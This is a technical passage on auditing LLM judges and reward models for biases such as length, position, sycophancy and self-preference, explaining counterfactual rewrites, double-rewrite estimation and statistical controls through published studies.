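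An auditor can also look for conflict pairs in existing data. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. Without showing GPT-4o the image, they had it mark the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. They then separated out the pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer, which made up 32% of one benchmark, and assumed that the more informative answer in these pairs lost because it was wrong.

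As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second. Its overall accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3, or about 66%. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score about 68%, slightly more than any of the eight judges tested. When Zou and colleagues discarded pairs until each group made up half of the data, several judges that had scored above 65% fell to around 55%, just above chance, because favoring the more informative answer no longer helped them.

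Length explains only part of this result. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between the two groups fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only one point.

Mistakes in the human labels could produce a gap even for a perfect judge. Suppose that the more informative answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and that people mislabel 15% of pairs at random. They will then label 29 pairs as wins for the less informative answer, and 12 of those labels will be wrong. A perfect judge would disagree with 41% of these labels, but with only 4% of the labels that favour the more informative answer. Zou and colleagues corrected labelling errors by hand, which should reduce the problem. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's result by itself, because almost three-quarters of the labels favouring the less informative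 answer would have to be wrong.

### Checking, ordering and counting the pairs

However the auditor obtains the pairs, someone needs to verify the match. Unit tests and reference answers can establish that one answer is correct and the other is not. To check that two answers are equally good, several people should compare them without knowing the judge's verdict. A program should also measure the length and formatting of the finished answers, a check that would have caught the 16 expansions that came out short. If a language model edited the answers, its mistakes may need a separate correction.

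Prompted judges should see every pair in both orders. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the first answer in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second in 4.2%. On average, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. Some evaluators record a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree, but this can discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, *Judging the Judges* found that this rule reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Averaging the two verdicts keeps more information. Reward models that score each answer separately aren't affected by the order.

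Random order also protects against careless human annotators. In *Judging the Judges*, people compared markdown with plain prose, and one volunteer picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, those picks split into 14 for markdown and 16 for prose, so they did not look like a strong preference for either.

The number of pairs needed depends on how large a preference the auditor wants to detect. If a judge never calls a tie and chooses the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, 47 pairs give an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The auditor needs about 190 pairs if the rate is 60%, and about 780 if it is 55%, so 50 pairs are enough to detect only large preferences. A non-significant result doesn't show that a judge has no preference. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 380 pairs.

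The analysis should also respect the pairing. For a reward model, the auditor can subtract the shorter answer's score from the longer one's in each pair and test whether the average difference is zero. To compare two judges on the same pairs, or one judge before and after a change, the auditor can use McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs that exactly one of the two gets right:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

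where $b$ is the number that only the first judge gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. *Judging the Judges* applies it to 400 pairs with human labels. With a more detailed prompt and both orders, Claude got 69 pairs right that it had previously got wrong, and 23 wrong that it had previously got right. The statistic is 45²/92, or 22.0, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

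McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the nine comparisons for one *RM-Bench* prompt are related. A judge that misses the error in an incorrect answer will probably miss it in all three styles. To get a realistic margin of error, the auditor should resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's nine comparisons together.

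## Rewriting answers to change one feature at a time

Few datasets contain two versions of an answer that differ in only one feature, but an auditor can have a language model write the second version, which is called a counterfactual rewrite. The auditor gives the model an answer, tells it to change only one feature, such as its length, and then compares the judge's scores for the two versions.

A short program can edit a few features, such as the number of blank lines, but changing length, sentiment or tone requires rewriting sentences. Language models can do this cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. These rewrites are only approximate. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses such rewrites to train reward models, calls perfect counterfactuals of text intractable.

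### What else a rewrite changes

An off-target change is anything a rewrite alters besides the intended feature. *VoirDire* reuses GPT-4 rewrites made to add rich formatting or references to answers, and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the text. In an example of lengthening from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the original answer says that exercise "reduces stress". The longer version mentions "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress" and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. It also has more jargon and more information, so a judge could respond to the length, the jargon or the information.

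Stricter instructions prevent only some unwanted changes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) builds its benchmark with prompts that tell Gemini 2.0 Flash to preserve content and structure as far as possible. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only the target feature, but it also corrected typos and, when an answer was phrased as a question, often answered the question instead of rewriting it. They added an instruction not to answer such questions. The auditor can write such instructions only for changes that someone has noticed, and small changes in grammar or tone are easy to miss when reading samples.

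### One rewrite or two

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), leaves the off-target changes in place but is designed to make them cancel. It is easiest to understand by comparison with two simpler methods. Let $w=1$ mean that an answer $y$ has the feature and $w=0$ that it does not, and let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. For simplicity, the formulas leave out the prompt.

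The naive estimate uses no rewrites. It is the simple difference between average scores, which could not tell judges A and B apart:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}R(y_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}R(y_i)$$

The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with its rewrite and averages the differences:

$$\tilde\delta_i=\begin{cases}R(y_i)-R(\text{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i=1\\ R(\text{Re}(y_i,1))-R(y_i) & \text{if } w_i=0\end{cases}$$

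RATE has the model rewrite each rewrite, which restores the feature's original value. It then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score:

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1))-R(\text{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i=1\\ R(\text{Re}(y_i,1))-R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i=0\end{cases}$$

To see the difference, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and scrambled letters in some of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. The feature under test was whether a review begins with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They published the scores of two reviews:

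| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, as if an opening vowel lowered the score by 2.4 points. The single-rewrite differences are −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. GPT-4o corrected the typos in the first review while changing its opening, so the first comparison is between a review with typos and one without. The double-rewrite differences are −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05.

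The second review also has an off-target change. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make it begin with a vowel, then wrote "My ex-girlfriend" when it reversed the rewrite. Because both rewrites say "ex-girlfriend", the change from "girlfriend" could not affect the comparison between them.

The scores also show how much the off-target changes matter. An original and the rewrite of its rewrite have the same value of the feature, so any consistent gap between their scores comes from something else. In the first review the gap is 2 points. If such a gap appears across a dataset, single rewrites are unreliable there.

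### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o corrects typos as often when adding the feature as when removing it. The second is that the changes have an additive effect on the score. If $z$ is everything that the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ is everything it may alter by accident, the score must have the form

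$$R=f(w,z)+g(\xi)$$

For an answer that starts with the feature, the first rewrite scores $f(0,z)+g(\tilde\xi)$ and the second scores $f(1,z)+g(\tilde{\tilde\xi})$. By the first assumption, $\tilde\xi$ and $\tilde{\tilde\xi}$ come from the same distribution, so the two $g$ terms have the same average. Subtracting the first score from the second therefore leaves, on average, $f(1,z)-f(0,z)$, the effect of the feature. The errors only have to cancel over the dataset, not within each pair.

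Rewrites that change length can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose a set of correct answers is half long and half short, and GPT-4o drops an essential step from a quarter of the answers it shortens but never restores a missing one. Judge A gives 2 points for correctness and none for length. When a long answer loses its step in the first rewrite, the step is still missing from the second, so both rewrites score 0 and the difference is 0. A short answer stays correct when lengthened, but the second rewrite shortens it and drops the step a quarter of the time, so the long version scores 0.5 points more on average. Averaged over the set, the method gives a length effect of 0.25 points for a judge that ignores length.

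The auditor can spot signs of such a problem by comparing separate estimates for the two groups, here 0 and 0.5. A difference isn't proof, since the feature may affect answers that originally had it differently from answers that didn't.

The second assumption fails if a judge reacts to a feature differently in sloppy and polished text. For example, a reward model might deduct a point for typos in formal answers but not in casual ones. In a dataset full of typos, making a casual answer formal would lower its score by a point. RATE would measure no effect, because neither of the versions it compares has typos. Its result applies to GPT-4o's prose, which may differ from the prose the judge scores in use.

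### Tests with known answers

As the number of typos in reviews beginning with a vowel increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became steadily more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. GPT-4o didn't have to correct every typo for the double rewrite to work. In one published review, it tidied only the opening sentence and left "ealry reviewers" and "shwogirls" further down. Both rewrites scored 0.062 because they contained the same remaining typos, while the original scored 0.052.

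In another test, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. Its output should depend on whether a review is positive and hardly at all on length. They selected about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, raising the share of positive reviews that were long from half to all. The naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

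The right answer in both tests is approximately zero, so a method that always reported zero would pass them. A third test, on the effect of helpfulness, gave a positive estimate that stayed almost constant as Reber and colleagues increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, but nobody knows the true size of that effect. The tests are therefore better evidence that RATE resists false alarms from correlated features than that it measures real effects accurately.

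### Checking both directions

Single rewrites are still useful if the auditor makes them in both directions. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, tested whether its judge was responding to ideas or to writing style. A language model rewrote 25 human answers in a chatbot's polished style and 25 chatbot answers in a casual human style, keeping the ideas the same. On a scale from 10 to 50, scores rose by 0.40 for the answers rewritten in the polished style and by 0.52 for those rewritten in the casual style.

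If the judge preferred polish, one of these figures should have been positive and the other negative. If rewriting adds the same amount in either direction and style affects both kinds of answer equally, then rewriting itself raises the score by about 0.46 points and polish lowers it by about 0.06. An experiment that only polished the human answers might have suggested a slight preference for polish. *AGC-Bench* acknowledges that fifty answers are too few to rule out a small effect of style.

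He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to describe what makes a reward model prefer one answer to another. To test a description, they also edit in both directions, adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A language model first quotes the passages that show the behaviour, and the rewriter edits outside them only where the text would otherwise stop making sense.

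In the best result, adding the behaviour raised the score 65% of the time and removing it lowered the score 59% of the time, but both happened in only 48% of cases. So about a quarter of the descriptions that passed the addition test failed the removal test. The behaviour may matter in only one of the two answers, or a rewrite may have changed something else that affected one of the scores.

### Length effects in real reward models

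Reber and colleagues then tested leading reward models of 2024 on film reviews, chatbot answers and explanations from Reddit. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Llama-3-OffsetBias was an attempt to remove several biases from an earlier reward model. It improved less on length than the naive estimates suggested, and may have begun to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

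Their appendix gives scores for eight randomly chosen Reddit explanations, mostly between 0.08 and 0.17. The average effect of length across the eight is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. In a further example, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, the effect changes sign. The original scores 0.113, the longer version 0.127, and the version GPT-4o then shortened 0.138. The longer answer therefore scores 0.013 higher than the original but 0.011 lower than the second rewrite. The first rewrite had also cleaned up a broken link and some loose phrasing, and the second kept those improvements.

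Nine answers are weak evidence about the average, but they show that the second rewrite removes the benefit of GPT-4o's editing, as intended, and may also remove part of the benefit of added information. An answer that GPT-4o expands and then condenses can keep the best of what the expansion added. In that case, the double-rewrite estimate is closer to the effect of padding than to the effect of a fuller answer. Measuring the effect of padding is reasonable, but a small effect doesn't mean the judge is unbiased, since readers may dislike padding.

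### Five exaggerated features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares judges with readers on such pairs. It tests five features, with 100 questions for each: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy each expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were about research on language processing.

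GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote the result to reverse the change. As in RATE, the judges compared the two rewrites and never saw the original answer. The judges were four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data, plus GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were prompted to judge. Three people also judged each pair. They were crowdworkers for every feature except vagueness, where the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

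The paper reports skew, which is how often a judge chose the exaggerated answer, and miscalibration, which is how often the judge's choice differed from that of most people. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7% (30 of the 89 pairs without a tied vote). For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often. Prompted judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

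Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy, it was 40.6%, even though the reward models and people chose the sycophantic answer at similar rates. They must often have chosen it in different pairs.

The reward models had only a modest preference for length and none for jargon when measured against an even split. They look biased because people disliked both. This helps reconcile the result with RATE's small length effects, since a judge can respond weakly to extra words and still choose the padded answer nearly twice as often as people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also used double rewrites, so the gap it found between reward models and people can't be an artefact of naive evaluation. *One Bias After Another* later found some form of length bias in all five reward models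 it tested with correctness held fixed, though several of the newer ones penalised verbosity. Reber and colleagues were right that naive estimates can greatly exaggerate the effect of length, but their suggestion that the bias is mainly an artefact now looks too strong.

The pairs have weaknesses. The vagueness prompt has GPT-4o mention many topics without enough detail, which makes the answer worse by design. The jargon prompts include no instruction to leave everything else unchanged. The prompt printed for reversing structure is the same as the one for reversing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers did use it, the "unstructured" answers may have kept their lists.

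### From the training data to the judge, and back

To find where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper concludes that training can amplify small imbalances in the data.

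This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The larger of those two imbalances is in structure, the feature on which reward models' preferences were closest to people's. So an imbalance in the data may explain why a reward model gives higher scores to answers with a feature without explaining why its preferences differ from readers'.

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They started with pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add an exaggerated form of it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one. They used 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

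| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose the exaggerated answer | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

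Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But disagreement clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness, and the researchers themselves were the human judges for vagueness.

The length figures suggest that the reward models learned to choose shorter answers more often, but not to recognize which long answers were worse. People preferred the shorter answer in about two-thirds of pairs. If a reward model switched to the shorter answer in a random 15.2% of pairs, its agreement with people would rise by about 10.1 points and fall by 5.1, a net improvement of 5 points. The actual improvement was 3.4. For jargon, the same calculation predicts an improvement of 15 points, and the actual improvement was 17.0. The intervals are wide enough that the reward models may have learned finer distinctions, but the results can be explained without them.

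Off-target changes can also affect this kind of training. In every new pair, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer and left the chosen one unchanged. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by penalising traces of GPT-4o's rewriting, regardless of which feature was being changed. A safer design would also rewrite the chosen answer, without adding the feature, so that both answers had the same traces.

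### Features that cannot be changed alone

Even a perfect rewriter can't change some features in isolation, sometimes because grammar forces a second change. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) swaps pronouns to test reward models for gender bias, and in 34 of 240 pairs, changing the pronoun to singular "they" also changed "was" to "were". In other cases, the feature doesn't apply to the text. When Reber and colleagues requested a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

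Some features are harder to change in isolation because they are part of quality. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine candidate biases, and found that a leading reward model often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing and answers with invented content. A program can add spaces without changing any words, but adding invented content makes the answer worse. He and colleagues give a milder example, in which a rewrite makes a forecast of 70% accuracy sound more credible by adding "roughly 80–90% confidence". The prompt gives no basis for that range, so the edit adds an unsupported claim along with a more careful tone.

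For helpfulness, the second rewrite can make the estimated effect less accurate. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data listed five hit songs with their artists and chart positions. The unhelpful rewrite was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier sentence that still named no songs. The original scored 0.102, the unhelpful rewrite 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068, so the single-rewrite effect is 0.043 and the double-rewrite effect is 0.009. Because both rewrites lack the songs, comparing them cancels out that loss as if it were an off-target change, although the songs were what made the original answer helpful.

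Seven of the eight other helpfulness examples in the appendix also began as helpful answers. Their average effect is 0.038 with single rewrites and almost exactly zero with double rewrites. An auditor relying on the second figure might conclude that the reward model is indifferent to helpfulness, when the rewriter had failed to restore it. Before trusting a double rewrite, the auditor should check that the second version has the feature again. The wording of the instruction also matters, because asking for a "more helpful" answer or for "additional relevant information" produces different edits and so measures different things.

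Completeness raises the same difficulty, since removing a necessary step makes an answer both worse and shorter. The auditor can separate the two effects with a third version, which lacks the step but has enough neutral filler to restore the length. If the answer is wrong without the step, the invented judges A, B and C would give these scores:

| Version | Judge A (correctness) | Judge B (length) | Judge C (both) |
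|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Step removed, filler added | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Step removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three judges give the complete answer more points than the version with the step removed, so that comparison alone can't distinguish them. The difference between the first two rows is the effect of completeness at a fixed length, which is 2 points for A, zero for B and 1 for C. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of length at fixed completeness, which is zero for A, 0.8 for B and 2 for C.

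The design assumes that filler affects the score only by adding length. If a judge also penalizes the filler itself, the first difference will overstate the effect of completeness and the second will understate the effect of length. Adding the same filler to the complete answer tests for this, because the answer's score will fall if the penalty for filler outweighs the reward for extra length.

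## Separating self-preference from better answers

Rewriting an answer can't cleanly change who wrote it, because the rewriter becomes one of its authors, so authorship needs its own tests. A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own answers by more than their quality warrants, and family preference if it does the same for answers from related models, such as other versions of Llama. As with length, a judge may favour these answers because it is biased or because they are better.

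A judge's raw win rate, the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer, does not show whether it favours itself or writes better answers. Suppose two judges each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's and pick their own 60 times. The first judge's answers are better in those 60 pairs. The second judge's are better in only 40, and it picks its own in those 40 and in 20 others. Both judges have a win rate of 60%, but only the second has favoured itself.

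### Subtracting a gold score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract the win rate that an unbiased "gold" judge would give the same answers. They call the difference the DBG score:

$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival's, and $b$ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answer. In the example, the DBG score is 0 for the first judge and 20 points for the second.

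Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold judge. On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The gold win rate for Qwen's answers was 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen did not overrate them. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased.

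A judge with no self-preference can produce the same pattern by making mistakes. Suppose a judge gets 25% of pairs wrong, whoever wrote the answers. If its own answers are better in 20 of 100 pairs, it picks 15 of those and 20 of the other 80, for a win rate of 35% and a DBG score of +15. If its answers are better in 80 pairs, its win rate is 65% and its score is −15. Mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, which raises the score of a judge whose answers are usually worse and lowers the score of one whose answers are usually better. The smallest Qwen model could have got its 41.7 points by guessing, if its answers were better in about 8% of pairs.

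The size of the quality gap also affects the score. With $b=0.4$, the DBG score is 9.9 points when the answers are equally good, but only 1.5 points when the judge's own answer is better by $\delta=3$. Two judges with the same bias can therefore have very different scores if one judge's answers are compared with those of a weaker model.

The gold judges may also share the bias. If a judge gives its own answers 60% when they deserve 50%, and the gold panel gives them 58% because it favors the same style, the DBG score is 2 points instead of 10. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing models of different types from those on the panel, but Google makes both Gemini, a gold judge, and Gemma, one of the models tested. They compared the panel's verdicts with human ones on 100 pairs and found 74% agreement. Both models in those pairs were versions of Llama, so the comparison could not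 test whether the panel prefers one family's style to another's.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that language models share a strong preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. A test that used a gold panel of models to compare a model's answers with human ones would probably count this shared preference as quality.

Human votes avoid that problem but introduce another. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025, revised from a 2024 version) used Chatbot Arena votes to measure how much more often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer than when they prefer the rival's. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the 1,960 votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the 278 votes against them, a difference of 52.0 percentage points.

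That figure may reflect errors in the votes more than bias in GPT-4. Mistaken votes can make even a perfect judge look biased, as they could in Zou and colleagues' test of informative answers. If GPT-4's answer was really better in 95 of 100 pairs and voters got 8% of pairs wrong, a perfect judge would score 0.62 on this measure of bias.

### Comparing two wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for a judge's ordinary mistakes, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They start with pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse than the rival's. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same prompt, which is also worse than the rival's, and have the judge compare the pair again. The self-preference effect is

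$$T=\mathbb{E}_x\big[s_J(x,o_J,o_R)-s_J(x,o_K,o_R)\big]$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for the first of the two answers listed, $o_J$ is its own answer, $o_K$ the substitute and $o_R$ the rival's. The judge that gets 25% of pairs wrong votes for its own worse answers 25% of the time and for other models' worse answers equally often, so $T$ is zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the experiments of four earlier studies, including one by Chen and colleagues. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, where the rival was again Llama 3.1 70B.

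| Size of the Qwen2.5 judge (parameters) | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

As models get larger, self-preference appears to shrink in the middle column but grow in the last. The smallest models are close to guessing, so they vote for any bad answer about half the time. The larger ones usually reject a bad answer, but do so less often when it is their own.

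Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, Roytburg and colleagues report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control, though about half of their experiments still show a statistically significant effect. The 10.4% is an average of relative changes, some of which are reductions of more than 100%. For example, Llama 3.2 3B went from 18.7 to −12.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the average, this 167% reduction offsets judges with a large remaining effect. Capping each reduction at 100% leaves about 15% of the measured self-preference.

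Both figures leave out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on news summaries, where the effect was between −18 and −23 points. Without those four results, the excess averages about 5 points. The starting figure also overstates bias, since any judge that makes mistakes will sometimes vote for its own worse answers even without bias.

Two answers that lose to the same rival needn't be equally bad. If the substitutes are worse than the judge's own answers, a judge that detects the difference will appear to favour itself. On average, the judges and their substitutes had similar win rates (a correlation of 0.85), which makes a large systematic gap unlikely but doesn't rule out gaps on particular prompts.

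The judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake twice. A model that wrongly rates option B as correct will answer B, then prefer B to the right answer when judging. It may reject another model's answer of D for the same reason, even if authorship has no effect on its judgement.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B, with standard errors of about 2.4 points. So a shared wrong conclusion can't explain the whole effect in these three judges, although one answer's reasoning may still be more convincing than the other's. When the substitutes came only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, the excess was 2.1, 3.9 and 7.9 points respectively, with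 standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Only the result for Qwen2.5 72B is distinguishable from zero, and only narrowly.

### Crossing judges with model families

A gold score is unnecessary if several model families judge one another's answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied both answers and a judge, but no judge evaluated answers it had written. The experiment produced 9,312 verdicts from 194 prompts, six pairings of families, two orders and four judges.

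Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, where a win in both orders counts as 1 and a split verdict as 0.5. Awuni and colleagues break it down as

$$P(j,c)=\mu+a_j+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ the general leniency of the judge, $b_c$ the strength of the family that wrote the answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ any extra support specific to that judge and that family. Family preference is the extra support when $j$ and $c$ are the same family $f$.

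An obvious measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the other three. In a table with one row per judge, this compares cells in the same row:

$$P(f,f)-\tfrac13\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)=\tfrac43\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$$

The result includes $b_f$, so a judge from a family that writes good answers looks biased. Awuni and colleagues instead compare cells in the same column, asking how much more support a family's answers get from their own family's judge than from the other three judges:

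$$P(f,f)-\tfrac13\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)=\tfrac43\,\gamma_{ff}$$

The strength of the answers cancels, because every judge in a column is evaluating the same answers.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference within the column, in points | Difference within the row, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | about +6 |
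| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | about +6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

Compared by column, Qwen and Yi favor their own families equally. Compared by row, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The average family preference across the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

The column comparison removes only the quality that the judges recognise equally well. Suppose Yi's answers have a real merit, such as a clearer structure, that only the Yi judge notices. The judge would be right to favour them, yet the difference would count as family preference. Awuni and colleagues checked for this by adding human verdicts to a regression on 248 pairs. If the judges were responding to merits that people could also see, the coefficient for belonging to the same family should have fallen. Instead it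 rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. The check covers only pairs on which two annotators agreed, about two-thirds of those they labelled, so it provides little evidence about pairs where quality is hard to judge.

Inconsistent verdicts may also hide some of the preference. Changing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Awuni and colleagues score these cases as ties, which removes the effect of position but also any family preference the judge might otherwise have shown. The average difference was 21.1 points among consistent verdicts alone, but this isn't a better estimate because Qwen contributed many more consistent verdicts than Gemma.

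Every judge in this panel distributes the same total support, so leniency cannot distort the comparison as it can with raw scores. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the scores that different judges gave the same answer. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge called Terra had the lowest self-preference, −0.75, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low scores and everyone else's even lower ones. Measured by rank, all the judges favoured themselves, by between 0.32 and 2.94 positions.

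### Changing only the label

Authorship can affect a judge through traces in the text and through a statement of who wrote it. An auditor can change the statement without changing the answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested both effects on a task with no generated prose.

Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story constraints. Because all the sentences came from the same list, the selections did not reflect any model's writing style. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

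Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. To separate self-preference from better selections, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model with one term for whether the selection was the judge's own, and others for the judge's severity, the quality of the model that made the selection, and the individual selection. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

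Leaving out two judges after seeing their scores is a weak basis for claiming that self-preference vanished. A further analysis supports the claim better, since it kept all ten judges, allowed the effect to differ between them, and found no significant average effect. But the effect varied widely between judges, by roughly half a point, so some judges could favour themselves and others do the reverse even with an average near zero.

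In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with one of another model's that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each selection twice, once labeled as its own and once labeled as from "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Average score with the "own" label | Average score with the "other" label |
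|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

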